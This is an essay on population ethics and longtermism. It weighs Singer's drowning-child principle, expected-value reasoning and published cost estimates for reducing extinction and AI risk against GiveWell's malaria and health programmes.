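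Singer had a theoretical reason to hesitate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reviewed the first edition of *Practical Ethics* and objected that people are as replaceable for a preference utilitarian as for any other utilitarian. If the point is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, satisfying new preferences can make up for the ones that a killing frustrates. Singer answered in the third edition that creating a preference and then satisfying it is not in itself a gain. We have a reason to give water to someone who is thirsty, but no reason to make people thirsty so that they can drink. He proposes thinking of each unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger, so that satisfying the preference only cancels the debit.

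On the debit view, it is wrong to create a miserable child, because the child will have many preferences that nobody can satisfy, and neutral to create a child whose preferences will all be satisfied. The view also explains why the second woman should wait and why we should choose Sustainability, since the alternative in each case leaves larger debits. But everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied, so the view implies that even the best human life ends slightly in debit and that it would have been better if none of us had ever lived. Singer had adopted the theory to explain why people are irreplaceable, but it also seemed to imply that we should choose extinction through the last-generation plan, which he calls Party & Go in the book.

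To avoid this, he added a second kind of value. He compared a universe that never contains any sentient life with one that contains several billion people who have friends, raise children, do meaningful work and write music as good as Mozart's, though they die with some desires unsatisfied. He found it obvious that the second is better. Preferences cannot explain why, so he suggested that some things are valuable whether or not anyone prefers them, perhaps only pleasure, or perhaps love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty as well. This gave him a reason to reject Party & Go.

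Singer recognized that this created a problem. A utilitarian with one kind of value never has to explain how to weigh it against another, but Singer now had two and no clear way to decide between them when they conflicted. He admitted that a preference utilitarian could accept that the empty universe is just as good, and attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to have children and care for them. He also said that our universe, unlike his imaginary one, might contain more misery than happiness. In the preface he wrote that, of everything in the book, the passages on these questions had left him in "the greatest philosophical uncertainty."

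This position is also too weak to support the 2013 essay's claim that the deaths of billions are a small part of the loss. Someone can agree that a universe with several billion flourishing people is better than an empty one without agreeing that a thousand times as many people would be a thousand times better. The essay's claim depends on something like the second judgment, which Singer had not defended in 2011.

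### From preferences to pleasure

Over the same period, Singer moved from preference utilitarianism to hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that pleasure or happiness is the only thing good in itself. This change might seem to explain why he came to count future people, because a new person's pleasure can be a gain, while on the debit view satisfying a new person's preferences never can.

Singer gives a different account. His preference utilitarianism came from his Oxford teacher R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgments are prescriptions, more like commands than statements of fact. On Hare's view, to make a moral judgment you have to be willing to prescribe the same thing from the position of everyone affected, which means taking on all their preferences and adding them up. Singer spent years trying to show that it would be irrational to refuse to do this, but eventually decided he couldn't,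 because anyone can decline to use words like "ought". Under Parfit's influence he moved toward the view that there are objective moral truths, and without Hare's framework he no longer had a special reason to start from preferences. He also questioned whether it is really good to satisfy crazy preferences.

Singer told Wiblin and colleagues that he had abandoned Hare's approach perhaps 15 years earlier, around 2004. The change was probably more gradual, because in the preface he wrote in 2010 he was willing to consider that objective moral truths exist but did not yet accept it. He disagreed when the interviewers suggested that his view of population had also shifted, saying that he had been uncertain about population since the 1970s and that his view had not changed very much recently.

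The order of events mostly supports him. If Kazez is right about the second edition, Singer preferred the total view while he was still a preference utilitarian. Hedonism doesn't settle the matter either, since a hedonist can hold the prior-existence view and try to maximise pleasure only for those who will exist anyway. But once Singer believed that pleasure is good whether or not anyone wants it, he no longer needed the debit view and could more easily say that a happy life adds something to the world.

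### Acting without being sure

Singer's new position appears most fully in a book about Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who wrote of taking "the point of view of the universe". According to the Carnegie Council, which interviewed Singer about the idea, this means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, now or in the future. That principle does not by itself make extinction a great loss, because people who accept it can still disagree about whether it is better for more people to live.

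de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014), in *The Point of View of the Universe*, deal with that disagreement by asking what to do if we are unsure. Even someone who finds the prior-existence view more plausible should admit that it could be mistaken, they argue, and so should give some value to the lives of possible people. They suggest, as an example, 10 per cent of the value of a similar life that someone is living now. So many people will exist only if we avoid extinction that reducing the risk will "often" still be highly cost-effective. They add a condition, that we have some understanding of what will reduce it.

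This is more guarded than the 2013 essay, which argued directly that existence can benefit a person. Singer kept returning to the subject, and devoted a chapter to extinction in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), his book about effective altruism. In 2019 he was still not confident in the total view, but he was sympathetic to it because it was consistent and he had no better alternative. He was "somewhat inclined" to accept the repugnant conclusion and distrust the intuition against it. He again argued that his uncertainty was a reason to give significant weight to people who might never live.

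Counting people who may never exist at 10 per cent of full value doesn't change the result of Pettigrew's comparison between preventing malaria and reducing the risk of extinction. He credits reducing the risk of extinction with 9,000 expected years, nearly all of which would belong to such people. At a tenth of their value, those years still amount to 900, against 630 for malaria prevention. Malaria prevention comes out ahead only if we value them at less than 7 per cent, or less than 0.7 per cent if the future could be ten times as large. So a donor who accepts this reasoning hardly needs to decide between the two views. The argument depends much more on the size of the future and on whether the money reduces the risk at all.

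The debit view is another possibility, besides the prior-existence view and the total view. If it is right on its own, without the second kind of value that Singer added, each extra life makes the world slightly worse. Someone who thinks there is some chance of that should subtract something for every future person, and multiply that amount by the same enormous number of people. The debits may be small, since a happy person leaves few preferences unsatisfied, but on Benatar's view they would be much larger. Ten per cent is a reasonable guess only for someone who has already ruled out most of Benatar's views.

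## Does a duty to rescue a drowning child extend to preventing extinction?

The rescue principle can support a duty to reduce the risk of extinction, but only when combined with other premises. Even then, it does not imply that a donor should reduce that risk when the same money could save a child. People who prioritise preventing extinction rely on the separate idea that we ought to maximise expected value, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether morality requires this.

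### From the pond to the species

Commentators often describe the extension as a short step. A City Journal review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* presents longtermism as an extension of the drowning-child argument: if distance in space makes no moral difference, it is hard to see how distance in time could. Chugg describes the same reasoning in *What we don't owe the future* but rejects its conclusion. According to a review in The Philosopher, MacAskill gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass on a mountain trail. If a girl hurts herself on the glass, that person is to blame whether it happens the next day or in the next century.

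Singer would surely agree. But the example takes for granted that there will be a girl. If humanity dies out first, nobody will walk the trail and nobody will bleed. MacAskill's example shows that the date of an injury doesn't matter, and leaves open whether it would be bad if there were no one to injure. An argument that reaches extinction needs more steps:

1. Human extinction would be very bad, mainly because no more generations would live.
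2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. Making extinction less likely counts as preventing it.
4. People in rich countries can make extinction less likely by giving away money that they would otherwise spend on things of no comparable importance.
5. So they ought to give that money away.

MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) come close to saying that the duty to rescue a drowning child extends to preventing extinction. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, they argue that we are morally required to try to improve the long-term future because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small.

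Singer's principle is about preventing bad things, which plainly include a child's death and would include the deaths of everyone alive in a catastrophe. The principle is harder to apply to the people who would never be born after extinction. A century in which nobody is born is the absence of something good, and anyone applying the principle to it has to explain why that absence counts as bad. Beckstead, Singer and Wage called it an opportunity cost, which suggests that missing a great good is itself bad. But if missing any great good is bad in the relevant sense, the principle applies to much more than extinction. A couple who could raise a happy child, and would give up only some hiking and a promotion, would have a duty to do so unless the effort could do more good elsewhere. A defender might exempt pregnancy because nobody has to put their body at the service of others, but Singer's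 wording contains no such exemption.

Someone who thinks humanity is worth conserving can more easily extend the duty to rescue to preventing extinction, since extinction would destroy something that already exists. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, whom City Journal cites, thinks it natural to see a disaster that kills 99% of people as almost as bad as one that kills everyone, which is the opposite of Parfit's judgment. Anyone who shares Setiya's reaction can still want to prevent extinction, but mainly for the sake of the people it would kill.

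The third step is about probability. Suppose the passer-by cannot swim and has only a rope that has a one in two chance of reaching the child. They must obviously throw it, so a duty to prevent something does not require certainty of success. In Pettigrew's comparison, a donation for malaria nets is more likely to succeed than the rope, but the same money given to an extinction charity lowers the risk of extinction by only one in a million billion, so it will almost certainly change nothing.

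If "prevent" means making it reasonably likely that the bad thing won't happen, the second donation prevents nothing. If it means reducing the expected amount of harm, the third step is true, but the principle then already includes expected value. The rope example shows that probabilities must count for something, but not that a chance a million billion times smaller counts for exactly a million billion times less. The argument needs something like that for the size of the future to make up for the small chance.

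The two cases also differ in who gets rescued. If malaria nets work, a particular child is alive who otherwise would not be, and that child could have complained if the donor had kept the money. After extinction, no future person would exist to make such a complaint. Even if humanity survives, the action that saved it will probably have affected who is born, and Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future* (2020), remarks that it is arguably hard to call such people beneficiaries. Floris (2026) asks whether people in the distant future have a moral status now that would allow us to owe duties to them, rather than a general duty to do good.

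Singer's principle does not require that the duty be owed to anyone, so his argument can still apply when there is no victim. But it has less support in that case. Most readers are already sure that they should save the child, and they accept the principle because it explains why. A narrower principle, that we must help people who will otherwise suffer or die, explains this just as well and gives no reason to bring anyone into existence. Anyone who wants to extend the duty to future generations therefore needs a reason other than the drowning child to prefer the wider principle.

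### One sum of money and two rescues

If the argument succeeds anyway, a donor has a duty to reduce the risk of extinction and a duty to save children from poverty, but cannot spend the same money on both.

Singer's principle is easy to apply when the only sacrifice is new clothes. It is harder to apply when a child is drowning in each of two ponds and a passer-by can reach only one. Saving either child means sacrificing something of comparable moral importance, the other child's life, so the principle does not determine which child to save. Read strictly, it does not even require the passer-by to save one of them, though nobody would accept that as an excuse for walking on.

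If we replace the second child with the risk of extinction, the strong version of the principle might seem to give an answer. Perhaps lowering the risk matters so much more than one child's life that the two are not comparable. The donor should then lower the risk and let the child die. But this follows only once someone has decided how much a tiny change in the risk matters, and the principle has no scale for measuring that. One donor may value the change at thousands of expected years of life, while another gives it almost no weight because nothing is likely to come of it. Both can accept every word that Singer wrote. To choose between the rescues, the argument needs further premises:

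6. When we cannot do both, we ought to do whatever has the greater expected value.
7. Giving money to reduce the risk of extinction has greater expected value than giving it to save children now.
8. So we ought to reduce the risk of extinction, even though children will die whom we could have saved.

Singer's clause about comparable importance can work against the child in another way. He counted failing to bring about a good of similar importance as a sacrifice. If the happy lives of future people are such goods, a donor who saves a child may be sacrificing a chance of something at least as important, and the principle would then not require the donor to save the child. This holds even if the donor denies having any duty to create happy people, so a belief about the value of the future could cancel the duty Singer set out to establish without replacing it.

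In 2013 Beckstead, Singer and Wage supplied part of the sixth premise. Their claim that we should reduce a catastrophic risk "at an acceptable cost" has nearly the same form as the rescue principle. They measured risks by expected value, but did not add that we must always do whatever has the highest expected value. Beckstead had gone further in his dissertation, where he set priorities by comparing expected values.

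Later longtermists tried to make the seventh premise hard to deny by using cautious numbers. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of surviving another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. They think it would be arrogant to be more than 99.9% sure that we won't last that long. With ten billion people in each century, that chance alone gives an expected 100 trillion future people. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a million lives in expectation.

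### What happens to the duty to the poor

Mogensen argues from such figures that, under utilitarianism, any obligation to help people who are badly off now seems to be "trumped" by obligations to improve the long-term future. Most moral philosophers had overlooked this conclusion. For decades they had discussed what utilitarianism demands by asking how much the rich must give to people in extreme poverty.

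Mogensen estimates that at least 10 million billion people could live on Earth over the next billion years, if there are always at least a billion alive. He reports Bostrom's calculation that, on the total view, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be as good as saving a hundred million lives. He also tries two other ways of valuing populations, to show that his conclusion does not depend on the total view.

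Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how well people live on average. Suppose a trillion people will ever live, nearly all with a lifetime welfare of 10, but an illness will reduce the lifetime welfare of 1,000 people in the near future to zero. We could either cure them or take an action with a chance of little more than one in ten million of making the 900 billion people who come later 1% better off. The second option raises expected average welfare more. Another view, the asymmetry, holds that miserable lives make the world worse but happy lives do not make it better. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills small children painfully, affects one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate it would affect more than 30 billion of the people in Mogensen's long future, so a tiny absolute reduction in its incidence would spare more children than there are people alive today.

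But neither example is about extinction. If future people would live about as well as people have so far, preventing extinction may have no value under average utilitarianism. The asymmetry favours reducing future suffering, and a longer future will contain more suffering. So several theories support Mogensen's wider claim that the far future outweighs the present, but the duty to prevent extinction still depends mostly on the total view or something like it.

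Helping the poor would satisfy both duties if it were also the best way to help the distant future, but Mogensen argues that this would be a striking coincidence. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggests that a concern for long-run growth might even favour moving money from the poor to the rich, because the rich earn higher returns on their savings. Mogensen grants that there are many doubts about this, but uses it to show that utilitarians can no longer assume their theory favours the poor.

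The change also affects how demanding the theory is. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford defended utilitarianism by arguing that its demands are heavy because of the state of the world, where extreme poverty amounts to a constant emergency. Singer's conclusion that we ought to be working full time for famine relief also depended on the state of the world, so the demand would ease if poverty ended, but a duty to the far future might remain just as demanding. Mogensen describes a simple economic model in which everyone within each generation is equally well off. In each period, savings earn 4% and humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out. If a given percentage rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, each generation should save (4 − 0.1) / 4 of its output, or 97.5%. Mogensen calls the model a gross simplification, and a more realistic one by the economist James Mirrlees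 produced a figure of up to 50%. In both models, people would owe a great deal to the future even without an emergency.

Mogensen's most troubling point is that giving to the far future undermines a defense of utilitarianism by the philosopher David Sobel. Critics complain that utilitarianism demands too much of the rich. Sobel had replied that a morality that lets rich people keep their money requires others to endure hunger and malaria, which is a far heavier burden. That reply is powerful as long as the money goes to the hungry. If it goes to the far future, utilitarianism also leaves the hungry without help. Mogensen had been especially struck by Sobel's reply, and losing it inclined him to find utilitarianism less plausible. Someone who accepts the rescue principle can take this as a reason to reject the sixth premise and keep the other duties.

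### When the stakes are high

Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), offered an argument for people who are not utilitarians. Most other moral theories deny that we must always do what is best. Some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would have good results, and philosophers call these limits side-constraints. We also have prerogatives, which allow us to favour our own lives and projects to some extent. Greaves and MacAskill argue that neither gets in the way when enough is at stake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

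1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraints apply and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions that people face today meet these conditions.
3. In those decisions, the options that are close to the best are close to the best for the far future.
4. So in those decisions we ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future.

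Their principle about stakes tells us which rescue to choose, which Singer's cannot do. Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that it applies only under the stated conditions, but a choice between two charities seems to meet them. Giving to one rather than the other violates nobody's rights and costs the donor no more money.

Charlotte Unruh rejects the principle in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection by supporters and critics edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. She thinks the principle wrongly assumes that we have a general duty to do as much good as possible and that prerogatives excuse us from part of it. A non-utilitarian can deny that we have this duty and say instead that we should help others often enough, with latitude in deciding whom to help and how. On this view, greater stakes do not increase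 what we owe, because we never owed the best outcome. Giving for the sake of the distant future is then one of many ways to do our part.

*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, is the best-developed reply. He imagines someone at Singer's pond with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to save a drowning person. It would be indecent, he argues, not to press it and then explain that the rescue would not have advanced the cause of music. He then adds a second button that supports the arts, and only whichever button is pressed first has any effect. Some people may now think it permissible to choose the arts. But if the rescue button would avert a genocide, it is again indecent not to press it. Whatever latitude we have seems to shrink as the stakes rise.

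Chappell's example is persuasive, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks the size of the stakes makes no difference. It is less helpful to a donor choosing between funding bed nets and reducing the risk of extinction. Chappell's button averts the genocide for certain, while the donor's money makes a catastrophe very slightly less likely. Whether the stakes of the donor's choice are high depends on whether we measure them by expected value, so the principle has all the problems of using that measure.

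Chappell also argues that we should care about more than duty. He says a virtuous person wants to know which option is most worth choosing, not just the least they can get away with. Unruh had anticipated this and answered that if helping the present and helping the future both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the future's stakes make. Chappell finds this puzzling, since we can have more reason to do one of two optional things. He is probably right about that, but the drowning-child argument was meant to show that keeping the money is wrong. Chappell's second reply gives the donor a reason to prefer the extinction charity but does not show that buying nets instead would be wrong.

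### Ten patients and a hundred million strangers

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, objects to the step in the argument that adds up small benefits to very many people. She imagines a bystander who sees a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. Pulling a lever will save his life but make every passenger late. The bystander must pull it, however long the train is. If we could add together the passengers' complaints, a long enough train would make it right to let the train hit him. Curran thinks we should not add them, partly because no one person suffers the total.

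She then describes a choice much like the donor's. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it. Or he can fund research on AI security. In a country of 100 million people, everyone faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in the same AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

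The choice is easy if we compare people one at a time, because each patient stands to lose almost everything, while each of the 100 million stands to avoid a risk of one in two million. Less strict theories allow some adding up when the claims are close enough in strength, so we may save ten people from paralysis instead of one from death. Under Curran's proposed test, a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare someone else the larger. If Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road, with nobody else nearby to help, he ought to cross despite the tiny risk that a car will hit and kill him. So a tiny risk of death doesn't count against a near-certain death, and the 100 million cannot combine their claims against the ten.

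A defender of the research might answer that we should consider what will happen rather than each person's chances, because somebody will die without the research even if we cannot say who. This would work if the risks were independent. About 50 more people would then die without the research, and Arthur could cite those deaths when explaining his choice to the patients. The argument works for malaria nets, since a donor who buys enough of them can expect to save somebody. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody. The research has a 99.99995% chance of saving no one, so Arthur cannot tell the patients that he let them die because others would have died in their place.

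In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran applies the argument to theories based on what we can justify to each person. She assumes, in her opponents' favor, that future people have complaints like anyone else's and that their number is fixed. Extinction would violate the second assumption, and a person who never exists seems to have no complaint. These theories would then give even less support to preventing extinction for the sake of future generations.

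These arguments may prove too much, a worry Curran takes seriously. In one example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in the city below. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money could cure Donald, who will otherwise die. Surely a government may protect the city, yet the theory seems to favour Donald because the volcano, like the AI catastrophe, kills everyone or nobody.

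Curran offers two replies. The first is that a government protecting many places against many disasters can expect to save lives eventually, which justifies the programme as a whole even if no single project is likely to save anyone. She admits that this is awkward, because a useless project could be justified by attaching it to a good programme. It is also hard to justify a programme with, for example, a 70% chance of saving anyone this way, unless the theory allows some aggregation. Her second reply is that we know how to protect buildings and evacuate cities. The probability of saving lives is low only because the volcano may not erupt, and it becomes high over a long enough period. The probability of helping people in the far future is low because we can hardly control what happens, and it doesn't rise over a longer period.

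This second distinction is the more convincing one, but it also limits her conclusion. If a catastrophe might happen within decades, people could influence the danger in the near term, even if most of the victims would have lived much later. If they know how to prevent it, their position is closer to that of the engineers on the volcano. Curran expects any programme to need an impractical number of projects before we could expect it to prevent a catastrophe. That is an empirical claim, and people who believe the risk is high and a large effort could reduce it substantially will reject it.

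Karri Heikkinen finds the same conflict in Greaves and MacAskill's principle about stakes, and concludes that longtermists would do better to argue directly against theories that restrict adding up benefits than to accommodate them. Under Chappell's post, a commenter raised a related objection from Mogensen, that small benefits may add up when we judge how good an outcome is but not when we judge how strong our reasons are to bring it about. Chappell answered that it would be strange to think you ought to do something while hoping that you fail to do it. This is also something of a problem for Curran, who allows that the outcome in which the man on the track dies might be better. She could reply that she hopes the bystander saves him, and that a larger sum of small benefits doesn't determine what we should hope for.

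### How much future is there to save?

The seventh premise also has problems. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that we should multiply probabilities by values, but disputes the numbers longtermists use. He thinks they have inflated the value of reducing existential risk "by many orders of magnitude" (introduction).

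His first objection is that they confuse the risk in a particular period with the total risk over the whole future. Suppose that humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century. It can expect to survive four more centuries. If we removed all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries, it could expect to survive five. If the risk were 1% in every century, removing this century's risk would raise the expected number from 99 to 100. Either way the gain is one century, which is no more than Beckstead assigned to a humanitarian success that made the present century go twice as well.

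The expected number of future lives is astronomical only if the risk of extinction falls and stays low. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, which Beckstead assumed, the average risk per century must be below about one in two million. No single donation will reduce the risk that far and keep it there. Longtermists often suppose that we are living through a "time of perils" and that risk will drop dramatically afterward, but this is a substantial claim about the future and needs evidence.

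Thorstad's second objection is about background risk. Someone who prevents one catastrophe saves a future still exposed to all the others, so the value of preventing an AI disaster depends on whether engineered diseases or nuclear war would soon have ended humanity anyway. His third objection is that some estimates assume the population will grow to the most that Earth or other planets could support, whereas demographic models project that it will decline. Thorstad concludes that correcting the three mistakes might lower the estimated value of reducing existential risk enough to threaten the case for doing it. He told Pierson and Gibert in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that some of this work would still be beneficial, but that preventing malaria might be worth more.

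The obvious reply is that we cannot be sure risk will stay high. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* starts from an estimate that 10^52 people could live in the future, and argues that even large corrections leave a very large number. The arithmetic supports this, since a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity reaches lasting safety and survives for a billion years is alone worth 10,000 expected centuries. Wilkinson also finds Chappell's 2023 response to Thorstad's arguments persuasive.

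But nobody has measured the one chance in a thousand. Thorstad complained to Pierson and Gibert that such hypotheses lack the kind of evidence he admired in the movement's work on global health. A donor who relies on them lets a guess about the next billion years outweigh trials of malaria nets. Putting the chance at zero would be overconfident, but almost any other figure becomes a decisive reason once it is multiplied by the number of possible future lives.

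### Tiny chances of enormous gains

This returns the argument to the sixth premise, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas examined in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years, with a probability only 0.1% lower, and keeps going. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket promises a number of years with 50,000 zeros and has less than a one in a billion trillion chance of working. The person will almost certainly die that night.

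Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond, all unattractive. We can accept the last ticket, which means being willing to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. We can refuse a ticket along the way, which means turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or we can say that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first.

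People who object that longtermism relies on tiny probabilities usually want the second response. They should admit that it has a drawback, which would also affect a doctor choosing between a treatment that saves a few patients and a slightly less reliable one that saves many times more, even though that choice has nothing to do with extinction or future people. Pettigrew's cautious decision-maker accepts a version of this drawback by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Longtermists who choose the first response have to accept that they should leave the child in the pond to drown if doing so gives them any chance, however small, of a large enough good.

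The paradox matters less as the probabilities grow. A donor who cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million billion has to rely entirely on multiplying that tiny probability by the number of lives at stake. A government that could cut the risk by one percentage point would have a strong reason to act on almost any of these theories, since the expected benefit would be about 80 million lives saved, not counting future generations.

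## Does the case for reducing AI risk depend on future generations?

Someone who cares only about people alive today can still have a strong reason to reduce AI risk, because an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill many of them. They also have a reason to pay for malaria nets. Which reason is stronger depends on how much it costs to make a catastrophe less likely, and published estimates imply costs that differ by a factor of several hundred.

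### The case from people alive now

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that effective altruists made AI risk needlessly hard to care about, often by first asking people to value descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. Yet the researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated in a report that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, had a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander's pitch to anyone under about 50 was that AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

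He thought that people who count future generations and people who don't would rarely disagree about what to fund. To show them disagreeing, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain, which nobody can do in practice, and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only the living would value both options at 100 million lives, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war.

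Alexander also made a more realistic calculation, in which a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives. GiveWell's charities could save that many for about $30 million. He doubted that longtermists were asking for $30 million to reduce the risk by only one in a million, since he thought the money could probably reduce it by far more. He gave no evidence for this claim, although the comparison with aid depends on it.

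*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, makes a fuller case using the method American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Toby Ord had put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

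Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, with up to $10 billion of that going to AI, and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved through small reductions in risk at $7 million or more, so the benefit is at least $1.27 trillion. It falls to $646 billion if it is discounted heavily and assumed to arrive only at the end of the decade. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share of the benefit, about $517 billion, still exceeds the cost.

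Shulman and Thornley consider this a better basis for policy than longtermism, which would in principle justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. They doubt that any democratic government could sustain a policy that required such sacrifices.

But the paper's test is far easier to pass than a donor's. A government that will pay $7 million to save a life will pay about 1,400 times what GiveWell's charities need. Counting everyone in the world, not only Americans, a 0.1-point reduction in risk saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. If the reduction is 0.5 points, the best guess in the paper, the cost is $16,000 each. The package could therefore be good value for the US government and still be a worse use of a donation than malaria nets.

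### A one-in-a-million reduction

*GiveWell's 2025 Metrics and Impact* (August 2026) reports that GiveWell directed $427 million to health and development programmes in the year to January 2026, and estimates that they will save 86,000 lives, which is roughly $5,000 per life.

Suppose a donor could lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, this would save 8,200 lives in expectation. Saving that many lives through GiveWell would cost about $41 million, so the reduction in risk does more good per dollar than aid if it costs less than that.

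If the donor also counts 100 billion people who will live only if humanity survives, the same reduction saves 108,200 lives in expectation. The donor should then be willing to pay up to about $540 million for it, about thirteen times as much as without future generations. With the 100 trillion future people that MacAskill and colleagues expect, the maximum would be about $500 billion.

The smaller number amounts to ten centuries with ten billion people in each. Humanity could expect to last about that long if Thorstad's constant risk were 10% per century, so the number is not an especially conservative guess.

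This comparison is too simple in several ways. The $427 million includes grants for purposes other than preventing deaths, such as raising incomes, while the 86,000 lives come only from grants with reduced mortality as a main goal. The life-saving grants alone must therefore cost less than $5,000 a life on average. A year earlier, GiveWell (2025) had reported $397 million and 74,000 lives, or about $5,400 a life, but the count of lives covered only 17 of its 55 grants. These figures are also averages, and the next donation may save a life for more or less.

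The comparison also treats all lives as equally long. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) uses a worldwide mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so the average person would lose 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow. Many of the people GiveWell's programmes save are small children. If each of them gains 70 years, as in Pettigrew's malaria example, aid costs about $71 per year of life, and the most a donor should pay for the reduction in risk falls from $41 million to about $19 million. It falls further if the catastrophe is decades away, because some people alive today will have died of other causes by then and the rest will be older.

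Counting future lives only in the case for reducing AI risk is also unfair to aid, because a child saved from malaria may have children and grandchildren. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, conclude that reducing existential risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard models of population, even for philanthropists who give equal weight to present and future generations. Donors who share Curran's objection to adding up tiny risks may prefer aid even when its expected value is lower, as the research group Rethink Priorities also argues.

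### What would the reduction cost?

Lewis was among the first to estimate the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risk while counting only the benefits to people already alive. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and also assumed how far spending would lower it. His model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. He thought this compared well with health care in rich countries but badly with the best global health programmes.

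80,000 Hours suggested a much more favourable figure some years before 2022: another $100 million a year would reduce the risk from AI by 1%. If this means 1% of a 10% risk, and the spending has to continue for thirty years, then $3 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and saves 8.2 million present lives in expectation.

Converted into a cost per life, with only people alive now on the scale, the estimates look like this:

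| Estimate | What the money addresses | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, before 2022 | AI | about $370 |
| GiveWell, 2025 grants | Disease and poverty | about $5,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | Nuclear war, pandemics and AI | $16,000 to $80,000 |
| Lewis, 2018 | All extinction risks | about $300,000 |

Donors who believe the first row should give to AI safety whatever they think of future generations, while those who believe the last row should give to GiveWell unless they count a great many future people.

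The estimates differ partly because they cover different dangers. Lewis assumed a 1% risk from all causes, while the calculation from 80,000 Hours' figure uses 10% for AI alone. They also make different assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk, none of them based on an observed effect. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match our evidence about this one. They claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand of those worlds. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but their claim is a judgement about what seems plausible.

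They can draw on a historical record for pandemics, which they can't do for AI takeovers. Something about as bad as COVID-19 has happened roughly once a century, and they show that their measures against pandemics are worth the cost even if those measures only make outbreaks of that size less common.

The AI part of the package may also be more cost-effective than the package as a whole. The AI research would cost up to $10 billion, which could save two million lives if donated through GiveWell. To match that, the research would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.04 percentage points. This is two-fifths of the minimum reduction that Shulman and Thornley claim for the whole package, and less than a tenth of their best guess. They do not divide the reduction among the three dangers, so readers have to judge whether AI research would achieve that much.

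### How likely is the catastrophe?

No one can reduce the risk by more than its total size. In a survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023, 1,321 people gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Other respondents saw different wordings of the question, and the survey's organisers report in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that each version had a median of 5% or 10%.

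Estimates of the risk vary with who is asked. Before the public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5%, though people who choose to attend a discussion of AI risk are not a random sample. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer of 241 AI models to the survey question. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human experts gave. The models' agreement is weak evidence, since developers train them on much of the same text.

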